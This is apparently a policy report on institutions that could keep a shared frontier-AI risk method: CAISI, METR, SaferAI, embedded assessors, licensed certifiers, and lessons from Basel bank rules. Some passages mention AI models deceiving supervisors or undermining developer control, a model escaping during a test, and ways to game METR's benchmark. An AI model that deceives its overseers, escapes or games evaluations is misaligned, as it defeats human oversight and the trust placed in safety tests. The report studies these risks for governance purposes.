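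An institute has no model to launch or customers to lose, but its parent department may still have an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth, and its instructions include protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. If a strict shared threshold would slow American exports, CAISI has a reason to resist it, much like a developer's. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon for this reason. Those departments would have interests too, but Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which a testing body could use.

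### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for CAISI

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed making CAISI the main US institution for evaluating frontier models. It asked Congress to make the centre permanent and give it more money, faster hiring, classified computing and a director who reports to a cabinet-level official. Once the centre had enough capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. A single federal law would replace state laws on the same risks, including SB 53.

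The testing would also have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it, a company could release its model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would be weakest when the centre was most overloaded.

If five developers each released a model that needed review every two months, and the law gave CAISI 30 days for each review, CAISI would face 30 reviews a year and need to run two or three at a time. If it had staff for only two at a time, it would finish about 24, and one model in five would reach the public untested. These figures are invented, but they show how a small staff shortage would let some models skip a compulsory test. Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic permission. The extension would give developers a reason to support more funding for the centre, because its delays would then affect them too.

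OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers, using measurements that the developers supply. This matters most for recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research), because nobody has an agreed way to measure it. Khan argues that whoever sets that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that government endorsement of a measure largely written by industry would be worse than a modest body without that endorsement. The companies should probably still be involved, since they have most of the data. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, get independent validation and keep final authorship.

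Khan also questions the plan to certify private assessors. There are only about five developers, so the government could test them directly, and companies would not be paying their own auditors. But the government would have to hire people from those same developers, and the blueprint contains no cooling-off periods or rules on conflicts of interest. The blueprint also proposes replacing state laws. If Congress did that before CAISI's methods existed, developers would have neither set of rules to follow for a time.

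Anthropic published a stricter proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The shared method would then need much more precise thresholds, because a company whose release was blocked or reversed would challenge them in court. OpenAI's version could start with vaguer thresholds, but developers could ignore them more easily.

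### International standards and the Chinese frameworks

A stronger American centre would not settle who represents other countries. Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares and rates three groups of countries in which institutes like CAISI and AISI could work on common standards.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
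|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, such as the UK, the US, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

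Fort meant these groups to work in parallel, with the institutes taking part in all of them to keep the results consistent. A practical advantage is that publicly funded institutes can give their standards away, while ISO and IEC sell theirs. But the network, which is close to Fort's first group, has done less than the table suggests. It took 20 months to agree on automated tests and has not attempted thresholds. Fort could not have foreseen that the American member would soon have a mandate to secure US dominance in standards. That mandate makes speed and legitimacy harder to achieve.

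No Chinese body belongs to the network, but China's developers already have a domestic method they could use. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds its own models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines", early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and "red lines" that a developer must not cross. The risks it covers include misuse for cyber and biological attacks and loss of control, so it overlaps a good deal with the EU's Code and the American companies' frameworks.

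That overlap would help in any negotiation over common scenarios. It would not persuade DeepSeek or Alibaba to accept results from CAISI, which is instructed to look for hidden malicious behaviour in some foreign systems, classed as those of "adversaries". American companies would be just as reluctant to give unreleased models to a laboratory in Shanghai. Each side could still run its own tests under the same published conventions, such as a common control group and a common way of counting blocked attacks, and share the results without sharing models or secret questions.

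On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The UN could bring in China and the many countries without an institute, which the network cannot. But ten friendly governments needed almost two years to agree on how to run tests that already existed. A text that the whole UN could accept by November 2027 would therefore probably have to be limited to the slowest-changing layer, such as a duty to test before release and to report serious incidents.

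## Independent research groups: METR and SaferAI

METR and SaferAI both started without needing anyone's approval. METR studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has about 25 technical staff, no legal powers and no member companies, but developers, governments and forecasters all use a measure of AI progress that it maintains. SaferAI, a French non-profit, works on how to turn test results into an estimate of harm, which METR's measure does not do.

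### A widely copied idea

In 2023, METR proposed that developers tie their safeguards to measured capabilities. The idea spread widely for one from a small non-profit, growing into the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies had by the end of 2025. But METR could not stop any of these companies from rewriting their own policies, and several have since weakened their pledges to pause.

METR still controls the comparison of the companies' policies. Since August 2024 it has published their wording side by side, and the December 2025 edition adds the matching passages of the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53. Readers can also see which harms a company leaves out. Six of the twelve policies cover AI that automates AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Magic. Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological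 weapons. An official could use the table to ask Meta why it leaves out other harms, but METR can only publish the table.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR owns the time horizon much more completely, with all five of a custodian's powers over this one test. It writes the tasks, decides when to change them, explains what the results mean, keeps most of the tasks secret and scores the models.

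METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful completion times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 per cent.

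As a simplification, suppose that an agent's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. Then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours succeeds at one-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time, at four-hour tasks 50 per cent of the time and at 16-hour tasks 20 per cent of the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore one hour. A rule that required stronger safeguards at a two-hour horizon would apply to this agent if it used the 50 per cent horizon but not if it used the 80 per cent horizon, so a shared method would have to specify the success rate.

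The name misleads people. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It also does not succeed half the time on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average can therefore hide differences that matter for a risk estimate. An attack made up of tasks the agent always completes would meet no obstacle, but a single step it always fails could stop the attack however often the attacker tried.

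*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and others adopted it without any formal agreement. OpenAI lists it among the outside evaluations of GPT-5, as a supplement to the tests under its own framework. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large expert review of the evidence on AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described it as the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Transformer complains that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success.

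These users cite the time horizon as evidence about the pace of AI progress. This is a weaker form of adoption than using the metric to decide whether to release a model, and it requires nothing of a developer.

### Revising the tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others were easy to cheat on. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, the UK institute's free tool.

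The revision changed the results for models that had not changed. METR lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, so the ratio between them rose from 16 to 59. If a regulator had set a threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it before the revision and above it afterward. A custodian that revises a test therefore has to rescore old models and reset any threshold that depends on it. METR followed good practice by rescoring 14 of its 33 models and publishing the old and new figures together, though some of the others were no longer available to test.

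The new tasks remained useful for only a few months. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". The simplified formula shows why this is a problem. If the ten longest tasks take 16 hours each, an agent that solves seven of them appears to have a horizon of about 37 hours, compared with 64 hours for eight and 144 for nine. The ninth success, which might come from a faulty task, more than doubles the estimate. In practice METR fits all its tasks together, but the estimate still becomes unreliable when few failures remain.

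Long tasks are also the hardest to time. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, while METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noise in the human times could lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent. METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

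The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI agents already help to find faulty problems in old benchmarks faster, but whoever maintains the tests apparently still needs people to devise replacements.

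METR keeps about 85 per cent of the January tasks private. Removing the public ones makes little difference to most models' 50 per cent horizons, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent. METR thought the model's high scores on those tasks were legitimate. The private tasks may not be fully secret either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper behind one of METR's main task collections describes each task, so a developer could have a contractor write similar ones for training without seeing the originals.

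METR also can't test everything. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a result, and METR explained there that it sometimes skips releases entirely because of limited capacity. As a research group, it can choose which models to test. Whoever maintains a shared method would need a duty to test every frontier model and the staff to do it.

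### SaferAI's risk models

A time horizon doesn't say how many attacks a model would cause. SaferAI tries to fill that gap. In December 2025 it published a general method for estimating AI risk in numbers, with nine models of cyberattacks as its main application. The method has six steps:

1. Describe a scenario, including the attacker, the target and the harm.
2. Break it into quantities that somebody can estimate, such as the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance of success and the loss from each success. For cyberattacks, SaferAI divides the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.
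3. Estimate each quantity for a world without AI help.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. The cyber work uses two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench, which is based on flaws in real software.
5. Ask experts how an attacker's chances would change with a model that reached a given score on the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible losses.

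In a Delphi study, the experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and reasoning, and then revise their own. SaferAI also used language models as simulated experts, which is much cheaper and would let it update the estimates often. But the simulated experts could share the same mistakes, and a developer that chose the model would have some influence over the estimate.

In an invented example of the last steps, fifty criminal groups each attempt four ransomware attacks a year, or 200 in total. An attack succeeds only if the group gets through all three stages.

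| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with AI, central estimate | Chance with AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 20% | 30% | 20–40% |
| Spreading through it | 50% | 60% | 50–70% |
| Locking the data and collecting a ransom | 40% | 50% | 40–60% |
| All three | 4% | 9% | see below |

Eight attacks succeed each year without AI, and the central estimate with AI is 18. AI made no stage more than 1.5 times as likely, but the gains multiply across stages, so the uplift factor for the whole attack is 2.25.

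If all three stages were at the bottom of their ranges, there would be eight successes a year, and if all were at the top, there would be about 34. The stages are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so SaferAI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. If every value in a stage's range is equally likely, 90 per cent of the runs in this example give between 11 and 26 successes. At $500,000 an attack, the chance that losses exceed $10 million is about 32 per cent, and a regulator could set a limit on that chance.

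But the simulation assumes that the experts' errors in different stages are unrelated. An expert who overestimates how much AI helps with the first stage will probably overestimate it for the others too. The true uncertainty is then closer to the full range of 8 to 34, and the simulation's narrower range is misleading. Anyone who uses such a model for a safety decision should run it with both related and unrelated errors.

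The method is also limited by its benchmarks. When a benchmark is no longer informative, somebody has to choose a replacement and consult the experts again. The benchmarks measure only what a model can do, so the share of attacks that safeguards block has to be estimated from other sources.

Still, SaferAI's approach has a big advantage for a shared method because people can see exactly where they disagree. A developer that objected to the 18 attacks would have to say which stage was wrong and by how much. SaferAI also doesn't need a developer's permission, since anyone can run a public benchmark on a public model.

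No frontier developer appears to use SaferAI's models to decide on releases. Most developers define their thresholds by what a model can help somebody do, so they would have to rewrite their frameworks to use a probability of losses. Publishing such a number would also be a legal and political risk, since the company would be admitting that it expected its product to contribute to crimes. The EU's Code of Practice accepts estimates in words, so companies can easily avoid publishing one. The AI Office could ask for numbers in its guidance and would then need a method much like SaferAI's.

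### Money, staff and access

METR gets most of its income from donations by individuals, the UK's AI Security Institute, and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. A small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't take money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees. A developer therefore couldn't cut METR's budget the way a member could cut the Frontier Model Forum's.

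The sums are modest. METR (2025) said each of its main workstreams could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors can also lose interest, and unlike a levy on the industry, their support doesn't grow with the number of models to test.

METR accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This threatens its independence less than cash would, because several companies provide free use and METR could pay for some of it instead. But METR could not use donors' money to buy early access to unreleased models.

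Staff move between METR and the companies it assesses. The original paper on time horizons, by Kwa and colleagues, listed an author who had already gone to Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

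The comparison with accountants is fair but limited. Accounting has many thousands of qualified people, so a conflicted auditor is easy to replace, but so few people can assess a frontier model that strict conflict-of-interest rules today might leave nobody to do it. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding but doesn't remove the bias.

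Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has over it. This is true, and more serious than the social ties. A company that dislikes what a group publishes may refuse the group's next request for access, and this risk can influence the group even if no one mentions it. The influence would be hard to detect because it would show up as milder wording.

METR has published some awkward findings, though. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in its policy. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that METR read the private version of the report and found that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested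 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could not have discovered this without access to the private report, and a group captured by the company would probably not have published it.

METR has also tested several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could publish, but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. This is the closest any independent group has come to applying one method across the industry. Meta took part even though it refused to sign the EU's Code.

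### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. The two companies then offered quite different terms.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff had started work with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can, however, require the removal of some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

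Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard. Its operational independence is less clear because its team uses Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, though security probably requires that arrangement. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

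On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four study how AI models behave or work internally. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
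|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Intended to be ongoing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | Models during training, testing and internal use, within agreed limits |
| Subject | Risk assessments of the company | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
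| Company's control over the text | Can require some redactions, no veto | Can request redactions, no results on internal-only models | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It covers computing costs but does not otherwise pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the final report will list the requests OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

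The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important restriction. Suppose Transluce found in December that a model in use inside OpenAI was deceiving its supervisors. The committee would know, but the public would learn nothing from Transluce while the model stayed internal. Such a model could already be helping to train its successor. The committee oversees safety, but it belongs to the foundation that controls the company. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep unreleased products secret, but a rule could still let assessors briefly state in public that they had found a serious problem, without naming the model.

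Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a step towards fulfilling that promise.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, offers a standard for judging both companies' new arrangements. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Anthropic's arrangement could meet the first recommendation, but OpenAI's pilots cannot because they last only six weeks and four months. Transluce does, however, have a clearer route for disputes than most outside testers have had.

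Embedded assessors don't yet share a method. Each team looks at different questions with its own tools, so a favorable report on Anthropic and an unfavorable one on OpenAI might reflect differences between the assessors more than between the companies. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes article that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. That would give reports a common form, but companies would still choose the claims, so a cautious company that made many could fail more often than a careless one that made few.

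Evaluators have begun to set common process rules. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent assessment. Readers could then at least compare how much each team was allowed to see.

Staffing limits how many developers METR can embed people at. Embedding six people at each of five developers would take 30, more than METR's whole technical staff, who also have to maintain its time horizon metric. Either METR would have to grow a great deal or other groups would have to take on much of the work, which would require a way to make their results comparable.

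### Licensed bodies in competition

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government license several private groups like these to compete as official custodians, each with its own standards and ways of checking that developers meet them. A developer that chose one and agreed to follow its rules would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over its customers' misuse of its models.

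A California bill, Senate Bill 813, would have created a similar system in which the state licensed private certifiers, and developers they certified gained some protection in court. It stalled in the state senate in 2025, and the legislature passed Senate Bill 53 instead.

Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach works best, so several should run at once. The private bodies would oversee whole companies, including models the public never sees, because individual models change almost every week. A private body could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

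Competition could well shorten the update lag. For more than six months, METR's tasks were too short for the best models, and a rival with longer tasks could have won its users during that time. Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did, which suggests that several independent testers notice when a test is no longer useful sooner than one does.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, but it would be worse here in one respect, because there are so few customers. With five frontier developers and three licensed bodies, a body might have only one or two clients and depend on keeping them.

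Ball's main remedy is government supervision. The state would audit the bodies and could revoke the licence of one that overlooked violations. The developers it had certified would then lose their legal protection, so companies would have a reason to avoid a body with a weak reputation.

The strength of that reason depends on how much delay costs, how likely revocation is and how much the protection is worth. Suppose a strict body takes six weeks longer than a lenient one to certify a model, and each week of delay costs the developer $100 million. Choosing the lenient body saves $600 million. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the government will revoke the lenient body's licence, the protection the developer would lose must be worth more than $12 billion to make the strict body the better choice. A higher chance of revocation would lower that figure, but officials might hesitate to revoke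 a licence if that exposed one of the country's largest companies to lawsuits. They would also need smaller penalties, such as fining the body or requiring a retest of the models it had passed.

The legal protection is also an imperfect incentive. It covers misuse by customers, so it helps a developer little if its own model escapes during a test, as OpenAI's did in July. Even for misuse, it is worth little if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what customers do. If courts often do, the protection takes compensation away from victims, and the public would want a demanding standard in exchange.

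Competing bodies with different baselines would also bring back the problem a shared method is meant to solve. The government could avoid this by setting one baseline, one definition of severe harm and one results format for all of them, and letting them compete on test quality and speed of revision.

It could also pick some certified models at random each year and have a different body retest them. Developers would have to cooperate as a condition of the licence scheme. If models certified by a lenient body kept failing the retest, officials would have evidence for revoking that body's licence before anybody was harmed. The retests would need public money, since a developer that paid for them would have some influence over who carried them out.

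## Older shared risk methods in banking, software security and chemicals

Bank regulators, computer security teams and chemical manufacturers have each maintained a shared method or code for more than twenty years. No organization has maintained one for AI that long, so these fields offer the best evidence of what happens when companies supply the numbers, when a method goes out of date and when members ignore it.

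| Method | Custodian | Who supplies the estimates or scores | Main versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel internal models | Basel Committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors | Banks, with their supervisor's approval | 2004, 2010, 2017 |
| CVSS, a severity score for software flaws | FIRST, an association of incident-response teams | Software makers, security firms and a US government database | 2005, 2007, 2015, 2019, 2023 |
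| EPSS, a forecast of attacks on software flaws | FIRST | A statistical model | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025, with new scores daily |
| Responsible Care, a safety and pollution code | The US chemical industry's trade association | Companies, later with outside auditors | 1989, 2002 |

### Banks' own estimates of default

The Basel Committee writes common rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It has no legal power, so each country turns the rules into its own law. A bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and must hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of the total. Under the first agreement, in 1988, almost every company loan had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of €100 million needed €8 million of capital whether the borrower was safe or risky. Banks could therefore earn more on a risky borrower than on a safe one for the same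 capital.

The second agreement, published in 2004, tried to remove that distortion. It let approved banks estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year and put the figure into a formula that the Committee controlled.

A lower estimate of a borrower's chance of default saves the bank money by reducing the capital it must hold. With the formula's standard values for the other inputs, a 1 per cent chance of default gives a risk weight of about 92 per cent, and a 0.5 per cent chance gives about 70 per cent. On a €100 million loan, halving the estimate cuts the required capital from €7.4 million to €5.6 million. The proportional saving is larger for safer borrowers. Halving an estimate of 0.1 per cent cuts the weight by a third, from about 30 to 20 per cent.

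Supervisors knew about this incentive and checked the models. A bank had to use a model internally for at least three years before using it to calculate its capital requirement, and validate it every year afterwards. But many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested how well this worked in Germany, which introduced the rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 chose the new approach, and they made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others still awaiting approval. Banks reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for the approved loans affected their capital requirements.

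The delay allowed an unusually clean comparison between banks lending to the same firm when only one had moved that kind of loan to the new rules. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default in the next year, but only the bank using the new rules gained from a low estimate. Its estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower than the other bank's for the same firm in the same year.

The averages for the 45 banks' loans between 2008 and 2012 show the same pattern:

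| | Loans under the new rules | Loans still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight from the formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues put the gap between estimated and actual defaults at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large share of the risk. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

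The 2009 recession cannot explain the gap, because the same banks' estimates for the waiting loans were about right or slightly too high. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the regulatory models estimated. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital, and under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

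Outright fraud doesn't fit the evidence well either. Behn and colleagues found that banks' default estimates for existing borrowers did not fall significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. The problem was mainly in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 than estimates for loans made in the year before it, and by about 1 point more in 2010. The estimates became less accurate once they determined how much capital a bank needed, even though supervisors had approved every model.

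A frontier developer that estimates its own risk has the same incentive, with a release date at stake instead of capital, and at least as much room for judgement. The German data suggest that this bias will remain even if a regulator approves each company's model, as the EU's AI Office in effect does when it reads a Model Report. The interest rates suggest that a custodian could also ask for figures a developer produced for another purpose, such as an insurance application or an internal forecast of misuse, and compare them with those in its safety case.

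The regulators set the formula so that capital requirements would be slightly lower on average under the new approach, to compensate banks for the cost of building models. Only the largest banks could afford to adopt it, and they expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. If a shared method for AI offered lighter duties to developers with sophisticated in-house estimates, it would probably favour the biggest ones in the same way.

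### The same portfolio, different risks

Germany's staggered approval gave researchers a test by chance, whereas the Basel Committee created its own by giving different banks the same portfolio. In January 2013 the Basel Committee (2013) published the results for a hypothetical trading portfolio that 15 international banks had assessed. Its July study of loans, *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), compared how 32 major banks rated the same governments, banks and companies.

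The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move an outlier's capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10 per cent benchmark. Two banks with identical loans and capital could therefore report ratios of 8 and 12 per cent, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

Agreement was closest for companies and weakest for governments. Governments seldom default, and the Basel Committee thought the scarcity of data might be one reason for the differences. AI catastrophes are far rarer than government defaults, so developers would probably disagree even more about their likelihood. They might still rank models reliably, but a ranking cannot show whether a model is safe enough to release.

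A custodian for AI could copy this exercise at little expense. It would write a file on a fictional model, including the results of its uplift trials, the record of attacks on its safeguards and a description of the attackers. It would then ask every developer to estimate the risk. Nobody would have to share a real model or a trade secret. Since every developer would get the same file, any difference in the answers would come from their conventions. This matters because, in the Committee's wider data on more than 100 banks, most of the variation in risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned, so published totals would have been a poor guide to which banks used lenient models.

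### The 2017 floor

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (December 2017) limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's capital requirements by setting an output floor. A bank can calculate its risk-weighted assets with its own models, but the total it uses must be at least 72.5 per cent of what the regulators' standard method gives. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion.

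The Basel Committee also stopped banks from using their own models where it thought the models could not work. This included models for shares and for operational risk, meaning losses from failed systems, misconduct and outside events. For large companies and other banks, they may still estimate the chance of default but not the size of the loss. One reason the Committee gave was that some assets, including those with few defaults, "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". Banking regulators gave up on banks' own models for rare losses despite having decades of loan records, and a method for catastrophic AI risk deals only with rare losses.

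The output floor could carry over to AI, but its level would need to be set carefully. In the earlier worked example, developers A and B estimated 0.02 and 0.4 added successful attacks a year for the same model. If a custodian's standard method also gave 0.4, a floor of 72.5 per cent would require A to report 0.29. A could then no longer release the model under a limit of one attack every ten years.

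That would stop A's optimism from deciding the outcome, but it would also remove most of the reward for good safeguards. A developer whose safeguards actually blocked 99 per cent of attacks could get credit for only a 27.5 per cent reduction. A bank with a good model might justify cutting a requirement by a third, whereas good safeguards can cut an AI risk estimate by a factor of ten or more. A floor for AI would therefore work better if it applied only to the uplift factor, and if credit for safeguards depended on how well they withstood attacks by outside testers.

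Basel III has a second backstop, the leverage ratio, that does not depend on risk estimates. A bank's core capital must equal at least 3 per cent of all its exposures, however low its models estimate the risk to be. An AI equivalent would be a fixed set of duties for every model above a capability score, regardless of its estimated risk, such as a month of outside attacks on its safeguards. It would be crude and would sometimes burden a harmless model, but nobody could game it by choosing a different control group.

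### Thirteen years to agree on a remedy

The 2004 text already gave banks an incentive to underestimate risk. The Committee confirmed the disagreement between banks through tests in 2013, and added the floor in 2017 to correct the 2004 rule. It planned to phase the floor in from 50 per cent in 2022 to 72.5 per cent in 2027, but delayed the schedule by a year during the pandemic. The full floor will arrive about 24 years after the original text.

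The United States has not finished adopting the package. In 2023 its regulators proposed a version that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 per cent. According to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), the banks ran a coordinated campaign against it and the regulators received more than 350 comment letters. The regulators withdrew the proposal after the administration and the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor changed. Their March 2026 replacement would lower the largest banks' requirements by about 4.8 per cent. Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve expected to approve final rules by the end of the year.

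Capture happened here at the national level, after a committee of regulators from many countries had written a stricter rule than one of its most important members was willing to apply. Michael Barr, the former supervisor who had championed the 2023 version, cast the only vote against the new one and warned that departing from the international standard on trading risk could start a race to the bottom. Similarly, a text that everybody had agreed on under an international custodian for AI could lose its force in the country where most frontier developers are based.

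The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the change. It argued that markets price a bank's risk continuously and react faster than any committee can. This argument is somewhat persuasive for banks, whose lenders and shareholders lose money when a bank fails, but much less so for catastrophic AI risk, because most of the losses would fall on outsiders and no price would reflect them.

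### Estimates without events to check them

Researchers could tell that the German banks' risk estimates were too low because borrowers default often. In 2008 the 45 banks had 51,332 loans under the new rules. For that many loans, an average estimated default rate of 1.8 per cent implies about 920 defaults a year, and an actual rate of 2.5 per cent implies about 1,280. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 60. Defaults cluster in recessions, so chance could move it further, but the estimates were too low in all five years.

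The estimates of A and B cannot be checked in a similar way. The chance of a year without an added attack is 98 per cent if A is right and 67 per cent if B is right, so a quiet year barely helps to decide between them. It would take about seven and a half quiet years to reject B's figure at the usual 5 per cent standard, and the model would have been out of use for most of them. Even if an attack did happen, investigators would have to work out whether it would have succeeded without the model.

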